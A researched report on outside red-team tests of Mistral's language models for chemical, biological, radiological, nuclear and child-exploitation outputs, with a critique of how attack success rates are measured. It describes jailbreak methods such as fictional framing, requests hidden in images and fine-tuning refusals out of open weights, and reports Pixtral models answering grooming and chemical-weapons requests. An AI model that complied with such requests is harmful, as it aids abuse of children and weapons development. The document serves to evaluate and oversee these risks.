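# Outside red-team tests of Mistral's AI models for hazardous outputs

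## Mistral's models and what an outside test measures

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and lets anyone download many of them. Since 2025, outside testers, mainly security companies, have reported that Mistral's models often answer requests that rival models refuse. Some of these requests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and materials, and others concern the sexual exploitation of children. Testers call the second category child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), which in these tests means text only, while Mistral's policies use the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

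Testers tend to summarize their findings as one percentage, which depends a good deal on what they asked, how they graded the answers, and which copy of the model they tested.

### The models

This report concerns four model families from Mistral, a company based in Paris. Mistral Large is the general-purpose flagship, and Mistral Small is a smaller, cheaper general-purpose model. Pixtral is a family of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Magistral is a family of reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer.

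A developer can offer a model in two ways, and Mistral often uses both. The developer can publish open weights, which lets anyone download the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run or modify the model outside the developer's control. The developer can also keep the model on a server and sell access through an API, an interface to which a customer's software sends prompts.

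| Model | Released | Weights to download | Hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 26, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | November 18, 2024 | Yes, research licence | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 (preview) | Yes, from October 29, 2026 | Yes |
| Pixtral 12B | September 11, 2024 | Yes | Yes, shortly after |
| Pixtral Large | November 18, 2024 | Yes, research licence | Yes |
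| Magistral Small | June 10, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Magistral Medium | June 10, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 30, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 16, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Mistral did not always publish the weights of its flagship models. *Au Large* (2024) announced the first Mistral Large, which was available only on the company's own platform and Microsoft's Azure cloud. By the time of *Pixtral Large* (2024), Mistral was publishing the weights of its biggest models, free for research and under a paid licence for business. Mistral Large 3 was released under Apache 2.0, a licence that also allows commercial use, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Mistral Large 4 followed as a hosted preview, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of its weights three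 weeks later in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. *Magistral* (2025) announced two reasoning models, a small one that could be downloaded and a stronger one offered only as a service.

The remaining rows draw on the programmer Simon Willison (2024) for the Pixtral 12B release, Mistral's documentation for the Small 3 date, and TestingCatalog for Small 4. Mistral also lists a Medium line, with version 3 in May 2025, 3.1 in August 2025 and 3.5 in April 2026. Willison (2025) noted that none of the Medium models had open weights as of September 2025.

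### How testers arrive at an attack success rate

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce outputs it should refuse. Sometimes the tester simply asks. Sometimes the tester uses a jailbreak, a way of wording or presenting a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that drew an output judged unsafe:

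attack success rate = (unsafe responses ÷ total prompts) × 100

Kumar, Birur and colleagues use this formula in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025). They work at Enkrypt AI, the security company that tested two Pixtral models in May 2025. Two raters labelled each response safe or unsafe, and arbitration settled their disagreements.

The rate of unsafe answers is easy to calculate, but it depends on how testers word the prompts and grade the answers. In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 prompts about dangerous chemistry. Fifty ask bluntly, and the other fifty put the same requests inside a story. The model refuses 40 of the blunt prompts, answers 6 vaguely and gives specific instructions for 4. It refuses 10 of the story prompts, answers 22 vaguely and gives specific instructions for 18. One grader counts every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, while another counts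 only specific instructions.

| Prompts used | Any non-refusal counts | Only specific instructions count |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt only | 20% | 8% |
| Story only | 80% | 36% |
| All 100 | 50% | 22% |

The same answers from the same model produce six different scores, ranging from 8% to 80%, and a headline could correctly use any of them.

Results in real tests also vary with the form of the request. Kumar and colleagues put 200 CBRN requests to ten commercial models in three forms. The median rate was 33.8% when they asked directly, 51.5% when they disguised the text, and 86.0% when they placed the request inside a fictional scenario.

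Test results also depend on what the prompts ask for. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts that an earlier team had written to breach providers' usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a developer's models. The earlier team had reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models in the category on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Such a test makes a model look dangerous for helpfully answering a permitted question.

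The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so a tester can repeat a prompt and count it as a success if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, a number of attempts that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published study, the chance is 98%. They also tested repeated attempts on an older Llama model from Meta, using the 160 prompts with no jailbreak. The earlier team had reported 31% with one try per prompt. With fifty tries, and the model set to vary its answers widely, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%, close to the 88% that the earlier team had reported for its best jailbreak. The graders were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it casts doubt on how much of the 88% was due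 to the jailbreak itself.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on grading, because it held the outputs fixed and changed only the grader. Eight automated graders scored the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the attack success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Wan's own labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The graders agreed on most of the responses, which were refusals or harmless. They split on 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that Wan had labelled as real successes. One grader flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff on a five-point harm scale also affected the rate, which was 4.6% when scores of 3 and up counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

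A grader can also make different kinds of errors on different models, which can distort league tables. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give unsafe answers half the time and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader catches 90% of one model's unsafe answers but wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the reported unsafe rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%. If it catches 76% of the other model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the reported rate is 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the two models are equally safe.

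The rates can still reveal large differences. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders scored one attack, which disables refusal inside the model, at least 58 points higher than the other. A gap of a few points between two models may come entirely from grading, but a gap of 50 points on the same prompts, asked the same number of times, probably doesn't. Even a gap that large is little evidence of how the models would do on other prompts. A red-teamer who only wants to show that a model can produce a certain kind of output doesn't need a rate, because one example is enough.

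### Refusal, accuracy and uplift

Most attack success rates measure only how often the model failed to refuse. Readers often assume they also measure whether its answers were correct and whether they would have helped anyone do harm.

The accuracy of a model's answers about weapons is hard to check, because testers cannot build the weapons. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instead trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. The jailbreaks worked, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. For a while this was reassuring, because it suggested that an attacker who got past a refusal might still get wrong answers.

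The argument that jailbreaks make a model less capable has weakened over time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's Claude models and found that more capable models lost less performance. The weakest model lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and the strongest lost 7.7%. The argument also matters less for any model that refuses little, because when a model answers a plain question, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak that could degrade the answer.

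Even an accurate answer from a model may add nothing to what a search engine offers. Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available sources. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can give real help towards severe harm, which is separate from whether it refuses. Many large developers have tied such tests to a safety framework, a published plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results.

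*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to measure uplift. Amazon's responsible-AI team, working with CBRN specialists from Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and had them write attack plans on paper for fixed scenarios. One group had a search engine, another had the model, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts then scored every plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing who had used the model.

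An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, reached at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. By that standard, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. But in all four domains, the experts had judged its instruction to be expert-level at rates above the study's 10% threshold: 69% in chemical, 68% in radiological, 26% in nuclear and 19% in biological.

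The chemical result is the most relevant one for reading a red-team report. A red-teamer would reasonably have counted many of the model's answers as successful attacks, but experts judged the plans of people who had the model to be technically no better than those of people with a search engine. Revised chemical plans did improve operationally and came near the threshold. Amazon responded to the radiological finding with new training data and updated filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds on a retest.

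Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out a plan, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have happened. The thresholds are also a matter of judgment, and a stricter or looser rule could have sorted the domains differently. Still, unlike an attack success rate, the study addresses the question that people worried about weapons have.

A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The model may contain a great deal of it but refuse harmful requests reliably, and if the weights are open, a user can train the refusals away.

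### Why the point of access matters

Whoever runs a model chooses settings that affect what a tester sees, such as the standing instructions placed before each conversation and how much the answers vary. The host may also add moderation filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. To the tester, a request blocked by a filter looks the same as one the model refused.

The same Mistral model can therefore behave differently depending on how the tester accesses it. According to The Decoder, the Mistral 3 family is available through Mistral's own platform, as downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and through clouds such as Amazon Bedrock. Mistral decides what moderation to apply on its own platform. A cloud reseller can apply its own moderation or leave it to the customer. Someone who downloads the weights gets no filter outside the model unless they install one.

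Mistral treats moderation as separate from the model. In its documentation, *Models* describes a moderation service that customers can use to detect harmful text, and in August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weights safety filter that people running their own copies of a model can add. Mistral made the separation plainest when it announced Mistral Large 4 and promised vetted partners "the same model with reduced moderation". A red-teamer with that access and one with an ordinary account could run identical prompts and accurately publish different rates of hazardous output.

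The right setup to test depends on whose use of the model is the concern. A company building a product on a hosted model wants to know how the model and its filters perform together. An attacker who downloads the weights has no reason to install a filter, so the unfiltered model is a better guide to that risk, and a good score on the hosted version is little evidence of safety.

The access route also affects whether anyone can repeat a test. Mistral retired Small 3 from its hosted service in November 2025, and its *Pixtral Large* documentation lists that model as deprecated since February 2026, meaning it is due to be retired. Copies of the weights remain in circulation, so a later tester can still examine the models, but cannot recover the filters and settings used with them on a given day in 2025. A smaller problem is that Mistral offered Pixtral Large under both a dated label and one ending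 in "latest", which can point to a new version without the name changing. If a report gives only the "latest" label and no date, readers cannot tell which version was tested.

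## Usage rules and open weights as Mistral's approach to misuse, 2023 to early 2025

When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it left users to filter harmful requests themselves. The company later wrote rules for its own platform, offered customers a filter, and joined two public pledges about testing. The rules and filter work only where Mistral or a customer applies them. People who download the weights receive only the model itself, which is what the pledges covered.

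### Mistral 7B and its first outside tests

Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence for use "without restrictions" (Mistral AI, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). It also shared the weights as a torrent, which users copy from one another's computers, so nobody could recall them. Alongside the base model, Mistral released an Instruct version, which it had trained on public datasets to answer questions.

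The announcement describes the Instruct version as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism". 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported, based on an archived copy of the page, that Mistral added that sentence only after the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger had posted some of the model's answers online. His list of 178 questions and answers included instructions for violence and arguments for discrimination. The model refused some requests, but inconsistently, and 404 Media found that it would answer one question about violence and refuse a similar one.

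Röttger mainly criticized Mistral for its silence about safety. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety evaluation or kept the results to itself, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit from the start. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write that they sent the unsafe answers to Mistral. Shortly afterwards the company added its note and wrote an optional "guardrail" prompt.

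Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at a conference that October that the missing filter "was not a mistake," according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). In his view, the best way to achieve safety is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it about what it may answer.

Mistral's guardrail prompt is four short sentences, placed before the conversation, that ask the model to be careful and avoid harmful content. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts it was given with the guardrail prompt in place. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability scored out of ten, fell slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58.

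Two groups of outside researchers, with some members in common, then tested the guardrail prompt on their own questions, and the model did less well. One group used XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones written to resemble them. The other group's paper, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), used 100 blunt prompts that nearly any model should refuse.

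| Test of Mistral 7B Instruct | Unsafe prompts | Answered without the guardrail prompt | Answered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own | 175 | Not reported | 0% |
| XSTest | 200 | 64% | 3.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 49% | 10% |

The three tests used different questions and grading. The XSTest figures count only full answers. Another 12.5% of responses (9% with the guardrail prompt) mixed refusal with help. Vidgen and colleagues didn't count an answer as unsafe if it was too poor to help anyone. They give 46% in one passage for the model without the guardrail prompt, but their results by category average 49%. Automated grading would have made the model look worse. When Röttger and colleagues had a program search the XSTest answers to unsafe questions for stock phrases of refusal, it found them in 7.5%, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 36%.

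Meta's Llama 2, the obvious rival at the time, fully answered none of the unsafe XSTest questions and gave no unsafe answers in SimpleSafetyTests. But with its original system prompt, it also fully or partly refused about 60% of the safe XSTest questions, against under 2% for Mistral's model without the guardrail prompt. Mensch was therefore objecting to a real problem. However, Falcon, another model with open weights, gave only one unsafe answer in SimpleSafetyTests, so a developer could release weights and still train the model to refuse. Dolly v2, also open, did worse than Mistral's model on that test, with 69% of its answers unsafe.

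These early tests provide little evidence on child abuse and CBRN weapons, the two subjects that later testers concentrated on. SimpleSafetyTests had only 20 prompts about child abuse, and Mistral's model answered seven of them (35%) unsafely. Neither suite had a category for CBRN weapons.

### The usage policy and its limits

The version of Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) that took effect on November 28, 2025 bans content about activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as weapons development, warfare and the running of critical infrastructure. It doesn't name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though "weapons development" plainly covers them. This version postdates these early tests, and earlier wording may have differed.

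The CSAM clause is stricter. It prohibits even attempts to generate such material, and Mistral promises to report all actual or suspected CSAM to law enforcement and to terminate the account. For other violations, Mistral may suspend or close the account, and it reports to the authorities "where appropriate". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same CSAM wording in a version dated June 11, 2026.

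The policy does not define CSAM, which could matter for text. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* defines CSAM as a visual depiction and uses CSEM for a wider category that includes grooming text and text promoting sexual interest in children. Under those definitions, a model that writes such text produces CSEM but not CSAM. The bans on illegal activity and on content that exploits individuals would probably still apply, but the automatic penalty might not.

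To enforce its policy, Mistral also needs to be able to see what users are doing and close their accounts. It can do both on its own servers, where Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) oblige customers to follow the policy and allow the company to monitor their use by automated means. A person running downloaded weights needs no account, and the prompts and answers never leave that person's machine. Criminal law still applies to that person, but Mistral has no way of learning about any misuse it could report.

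The scope clause of Mistral's usage policy excludes the company's open-source models, as well as products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. The policy therefore doesn't cover developers who use a Mistral model through a cloud reseller, who are subject to the reseller's rules instead.

Mistral only lightly supervises even paying customers who host its products themselves. Under terms from March 2026, it may audit these customers once a year, with ten business days' notice (Mistral AI, 2026). The remedies are extra fees and the destruction of unauthorized copies. The terms invoke the usage policy only for products that generate audio.

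### A filter that customers have to install

Sifted reported that Mensch defended the release and accepted that a company like his should supply the tools for making models safe. The first such tool was Mistral 7B itself, which Jiang and colleagues prompted to classify text as acceptable or unacceptable. On their own test set, 99.4% of the items it labelled acceptable were acceptable, and it correctly labelled 95.6% of all the acceptable items.

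Outside testing produced much worse results. Vidgen and colleagues used a moderation prompt from Mistral to classify the 3,000 responses they had collected from 15 models, and it classified 45% of them correctly. It caught three-quarters of the unsafe responses but cleared only 38% of the safe ones. Many of the safe responses were refusals to answer harmful questions, and the prompt may have been reacting to the questions. It flagged 89 of the 100 questions when they were shown without responses.

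Mistral added a dedicated moderation service in November 2024, over a year after releasing its first model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) announced the service's classifier, a model that only labels text, and Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API* identifies its base as Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model from the previous month. The classifier scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of nine categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, personal information, health advice, financial advice, and legal advice.

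Mistral used the same service in Le Chat, its own chatbot, but developers who built on its models had to add it themselves. In the company's tutorial, the developer's program requests three answers from a Mistral model and sends each one to the classifier. The program treats each answer's highest score in any category as its risk, then picks the answer with the lowest risk. If that risk is 0.2 or more, the user sees a stock refusal. Mistral tells developers to choose the categories and the cutoff to suit their own product.

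The classifier had no separate category for child exploitation or CBRN weapons, so they could be flagged only under the broad headings "sexual" and "dangerous and criminal content". It also read only text. Mistral had released its first Pixtral model, which accepted images, two months earlier, and the classifier would have missed a request hidden in an image.

Mistral replaced the classifier in 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* documents the older version and explains that the new one separates dangerous from criminal content and adds a category for jailbreaks. According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, customers can now also write their rules directly into each request. These rules screen the user's input but not the model's answer, and a customer can disable any category by setting its threshold to 1. On Mistral's own test set, the classifier caught 70% to 100% of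 violating content, depending on the category.

### Two promises about testing

In 2024 Mistral made two promises that went beyond its own platform. One was on April 23, when it joined eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, in adopting child-safety principles (Thorn, 2024). Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, organized the effort with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology.

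Mistral's child-safety page gives the full text of its commitment to "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of its models throughout development. The tests are meant to find out whether the models could produce AI-generated CSAM or CSEM, and Mistral committed to using the results in training. The commitment applies "within the bounds of law", a necessary limit because producing some of this material is a crime even for a tester. Since Mistral's definition of CSEM includes text, the commitment covers language models as well as image generators.

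Mistral AI also promised to assess models before hosting them, to assess those it already hosted, and to detect abusive content in both prompts and answers. It said it would report on its progress and add a child-safety section to its model cards, the public documents that describe each model. The wording is firmer for the specific measures, which are introduced with "We will", than for the principles, which are introduced with "We will work towards implementing". Mistral's page still contains an unfilled placeholder for a Thorn link, so the company may not have written much of the wording itself.

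Mistral made the other promise a month later, at an international AI summit in Seoul, where it and 15 other organizations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments.

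The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model's risks met or exceeded them. If no measure could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release it. The signatories also agreed to internal and external red teaming for severe threats, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

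The Seoul commitments are voluntary and apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that trails the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify. The commitments don't name CBRN weapons, though these are a standard example of the severe risks that such frameworks address.

Testing before release is especially important for a developer of open weights, because the developer no longer controls every copy afterward. Under the Seoul text, companies should also consider how well their safeguards work in the setting where people will use the model, which for a downloadable model includes private computers with no filter installed.

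### The argument for open weights

Mistral AI explained why it releases weights in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the day it announced its first model. The company called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", because public institutions and private companies could audit them for flaws and detect bad uses. It also wanted to let developers "customise the guardrails" instead of accepting a closed provider's choices. Its reasons were also commercial and political, as it wanted a credible alternative to what it called an emerging AI oligopoly.

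Mensch told the Sifted audience that a model is "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He concluded that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker". He made the same argument in November 2023, when European negotiators were considering rules for the models underneath AI applications. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a statement that Willison (2023) recorded. He argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the C programming language.

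EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and Mistral released the weights of a stronger model, Mixtral 8x7B, two days later. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that the release exposed gaps in the law, including the lack of mandatory basic safety standards and the unsettled treatment of open-source models.

Mistral's point about outside scrutiny has some merit. Röttger and 404 Media documented the first model's behaviour within days, and anyone who keeps the weights can repeat their tests. Tests of closed models are harder to repeat. Röttger and colleagues noticed during an earlier draft of their work that GPT-4, accessed through OpenAI's API, had given slightly different answers to the same prompts, even on settings meant to remove randomness. They could still test GPT-4 without its weights, so open weights aren't necessary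 for finding out whether a model refuses. Outsiders also can't see what a model is doing on a private computer, so they can't detect misuse there.

Scrutiny is also less useful if the developer can't act on the findings. On a hosted service, Mistral can change the model or the filter for every user at once, but it can't change copies already downloaded. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) raises this general problem about the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer can publish a corrected version, which most businesses would probably adopt, but anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file.

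Attackers have the same control that Mistral offers customers. They can delete the guardrail prompt or leave out the moderation service, which takes no skill. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but Mistral AI advertised its first model as easy to fine-tune and made the Instruct version from public data with "no tricks". An attacker could retrain the model not to refuse. One of the attacks in the grading experiment by Wan and colleagues disabled refusal directly inside the model, which also requires access to the weights.

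This supports Mensch's case to some extent, because if a determined attacker can remove the refusals, training a model to refuse may look like wasted effort that mostly annoys legitimate users. But most people who ask a chatbot a dangerous question won't retrain it first, and a refusal can stop them. The results for Falcon suggest that a developer could have had that protection and still released open weights.

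Mensch's position on responsibility works best when a business builds a product for other people. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website can install a filter and has good reasons to. But someone who downloads the weights to misuse them is both the application maker and the misuser, so there is no separate developer to install guardrails.

The comparison with C is also weak because a programming language doesn't explain to a novice how to write malware, whereas a model might. How much that matters depends on uplift. Supporters of open models usually reply, according to 404 Media, that the models only present information already on the internet. This was fairly plausible for Mistral 7B, since Jiang and colleagues noted that its small size probably limited how much knowledge it could store. It is a weaker defence for the much larger models Mistral released later, and only testing each model's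 capabilities would show whether it still holds.

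## Enkrypt AI's test of two Pixtral models, May 2025

The first outside tests of Mistral's models included few questions about child abuse and had no category for CBRN weapons. On May 8, 2025, the American security company Enkrypt AI published a test devoted to those two subjects. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report*, listed on the company's website as the *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report*, covers the vision-language models Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. Enkrypt AI reported that 68% of its prompts drew harmful content and that the two models were many times more likely to produce it than models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

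### What Enkrypt AI sells

Enkrypt AI sells security and compliance software to businesses that use AI. According to the press release announcing its findings (Enkrypt AI, 2025), experts with Yale doctorates founded the company in 2022, and its backers included Boldcap, Berkeley SkyDeck, ARKA and Kubera. Enkrypt AI's *Building Trust in the Agent Revolution, Together* describes its core team as mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists.

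The company has four main products. Its red-teaming software sends automated attack prompts to a customer's AI system to find weaknesses. Its guardrails are filters around the system, similar in purpose to Mistral's moderation service. Its safety alignment service retrains the model itself to handle harmful requests better, and its monitoring software tracks risks and compliance with rules. Enkrypt AI's *Comprehensive AI Security Platform* listing on Amazon's software marketplace gives a price of $25,000 a year for a business with unlimited users.

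Enkrypt AI advises customers to install its guardrails against the risks that red teaming uncovers and to fine-tune their models on data from the same tests. It also publishes a free leaderboard that ranks models by safety, and its *AI Risk Detection with Red Teaming* recommends the leaderboard to businesses choosing a model.

Developers are potential customers too. Enkrypt AI's *Turn pre-release red teaming into a release gate and a training signal* offers them tests of unreleased models, with results made public only if they agree. A company with this business benefits when it finds an unsafe model, because the finding advertises both the test and the remedy. This is a good reason to look closely at how the company got its Pixtral results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

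Anaconda (2026), which supplies software for building AI systems, announced on August 4, 2026 that it had acquired Enkrypt AI and that existing products would continue unchanged. It also described Enkrypt AI as a "compliance integration partner" of OpenAI, which made one of the models that Enkrypt AI had compared with Pixtral. The announcement gives no start date for the partnership, which may have begun after the test.

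### How the test worked

Enkrypt AI started with 700 prompts, 500 about CSEM and 200 about CBRN weapons. It modelled the CSEM prompts on tactics used to get past content moderation, and the CBRN prompts on realistic attempts to find information. Each set had four categories.

| Subject | Category | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| CSEM | Sexual acts | Sexual text about minors, including fiction and coded language |
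| CSEM | Exploitation material | Text depicting abuse, or simulated access to such material |
| CSEM | Blackmail | Threats to make someone take part in abuse or conceal it |
| CSEM | Grooming | Help with manipulating a child in preparation for abuse |
| CBRN | Chemistry | Making, handling, storing or weaponizing toxic agents |
| CBRN | Biology | Knowledge about biological weapons, especially the more dangerous pathogens |
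| CBRN | Radiology | Harmful uses of radioactive material other than in nuclear weapons |
| CBRN | Nuclear science | Enrichment, weapon design and the spread of nuclear weapons |

The CSEM set included scenarios Enkrypt AI calls "edge-case", so some of the prompts may have been less blatant than the category names suggest. The company's description of the CBRN set varies slightly, with one passage listing its subjects as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

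Enkrypt AI then turned every prompt into an image-text pair. With an image, the harmful request need not appear in the text that a filter checks, and Mistral's own classifier could still check only text.

The company sent the pairs to hosted copies of the two models, using Pixtral Large through Amazon Bedrock and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. The version of Pixtral Large was 25.02, which probably stands for February 2025. Enkrypt AI did not report testing downloaded copies or list any filters or standing instructions that the hosts applied.

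For comparison, Enkrypt AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also accept images. It did not report how it accessed them.

Enkrypt AI graded the models' text answers with what it calls a "human-in-the-loop" process, meaning that people took part, though software may have made the first judgment. Reviewers checked the CSEM answers for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage", and the CBRN answers for quality, relevance and possible policy violations. The company then calculated an attack success rate.

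Under the broad CSEM criteria, a model could fail by continuing a conversation it should have ended, even if it never wrote what the user wanted. A successful attack in this test therefore did not necessarily produce exploitation material. The strict standard makes sense for this subject, since a developer would want its model to end such a conversation at once.

Enkrypt AI did not report that weapons specialists reviewed the CBRN answers or that anyone checked their technical accuracy, so a success in that test means only that the model answered.

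### The results

Enkrypt AI rated the risk from the Pixtral models "very high" for both CSEM and CBRN content. It reported its main results partly as success rates and partly as multiples of the two rival models' rates.

| Result reported by Enkrypt AI | Pixtral model concerned |
|---|---|
| 68% of prompts drew harmful content | Both, on average |
| 90% of CBRN attacks drew CBRN information | Not specified |
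| CSEM content 60 times as likely as from the rivals | Both in the summary, Pixtral Large in the detailed findings |
| CBRN content 40 times as likely as from the rivals | Both |
| CBRN content 18 times as likely as from the rivals | Pixtral Large |

The press release combined the last two results into a range, stating that the models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information. News coverage repeated the range, including Davies's Euronews article, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*.

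The multiples imply that the rival models rarely produced harmful content. An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so if Pixtral Large was 60 times as likely to produce CSEM content, the rivals' rate was at most 1.7%, or about eight of the 500 prompts. Similarly, the multiple of 18 means their CBRN rate was at most 5.6%, or about 11 of the 200 prompts.

This comparison is the most useful result in the report if Enkrypt AI gave all four models the same image-text pairs, as the report implies. It suggests that a developer could already offer a vision-language model that resisted this kind of attack. The rivals' training might have protected them, or filters around the models might have. The Pixtral models, as Enkrypt AI accessed them, did much worse, and the gap is far too wide for ordinary differences in grading to explain.

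Harshangi (2025), Enkrypt AI's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral" and reflect wider safety concerns about models that accept images. The near-perfect scores of GPT-4o and Claude count against that claim, but a test of Google's models two months later gives it some support. Enkrypt AI (2025) reported that prompts combining text and images succeeded 52% of the time on CBRN subjects against Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is well below the 90% in the Pixtral report, though the two tests may have used different prompts.

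Enkrypt AI also said in its press release that the risks were "not due to malicious text inputs" but came from instructions buried in image files. Testing that claim would require giving the models the same requests as plain text, and the company published no such comparison. Mistral's first model had often answered blunt harmful questions without any image, so the Pixtral models might have answered many of these requests without the images too.

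### The two published examples

Enkrypt AI withheld nearly all the prompts and answers because of their content. It printed one CSEM example, from the grooming category, and one CBRN example, from the chemistry category. Neither Pixtral model refused either request, and the printed answers from both have most of the detail blacked out.

The grooming answers included statements that the content was for prevention. Pixtral 12B framed its answer as a way to recognize and prevent abuse, and ended by urging readers to report suspected cases. Pixtral Large described its answer as educational and noted that the conduct was illegal. Davies's Euronews article included both models' references to prevention. The visible parts of the chemistry answers contain no similar statement.

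These disclaimers make the grooming answers harder to judge than a plain refusal or plain instructions. Enkrypt AI had good grounds to count both answers as unsafe, because the user had asked for help with abusing a child and a disclaimer doesn't make the help that follows less useful. How dangerous the answers were depends on the parts that Enkrypt AI blacked out. If they were as general as the descriptions that child-protection groups publish to help parents and teachers recognize abusers, they might add little to what is already public.

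Two examples are too few to judge how typical the failures were. If each model received all 700 prompts once, Enkrypt AI collected 1,400 answers from the Pixtral models and printed four. It could not safely publish the rest, so readers have to rely on the company's grading for the overall rates.

### What Enkrypt AI recommended

Enkrypt AI concluded that the models might suit "narrowly scoped applications", but strongly advised anyone using them to add protections. It made five recommendations, four of which correspond to products it sells.

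| Recommendation | What it involves | Does Enkrypt AI sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Retraining the model on data from red teaming | Yes |
| Continuous testing | Repeated automated attacks on the model and on products built with it | Yes |
| Guardrails | Filters that adjust to the context and block harmful content | Yes |
| Monitoring | Logging prompts and answers, with a plan for responding to problems | Yes |
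| Risk cards | Regular summaries of the model's abilities, limits and risks | No product of that name |

The overlap was especially close for models that accept images. For the 2025 RSA security conference, Enkrypt AI advertised both red teaming and guardrails for multimodal systems, which handle images or audio as well as text. Even risk cards are close to its business, since its monitoring software can export risk scores and other measurements as reports for auditors.

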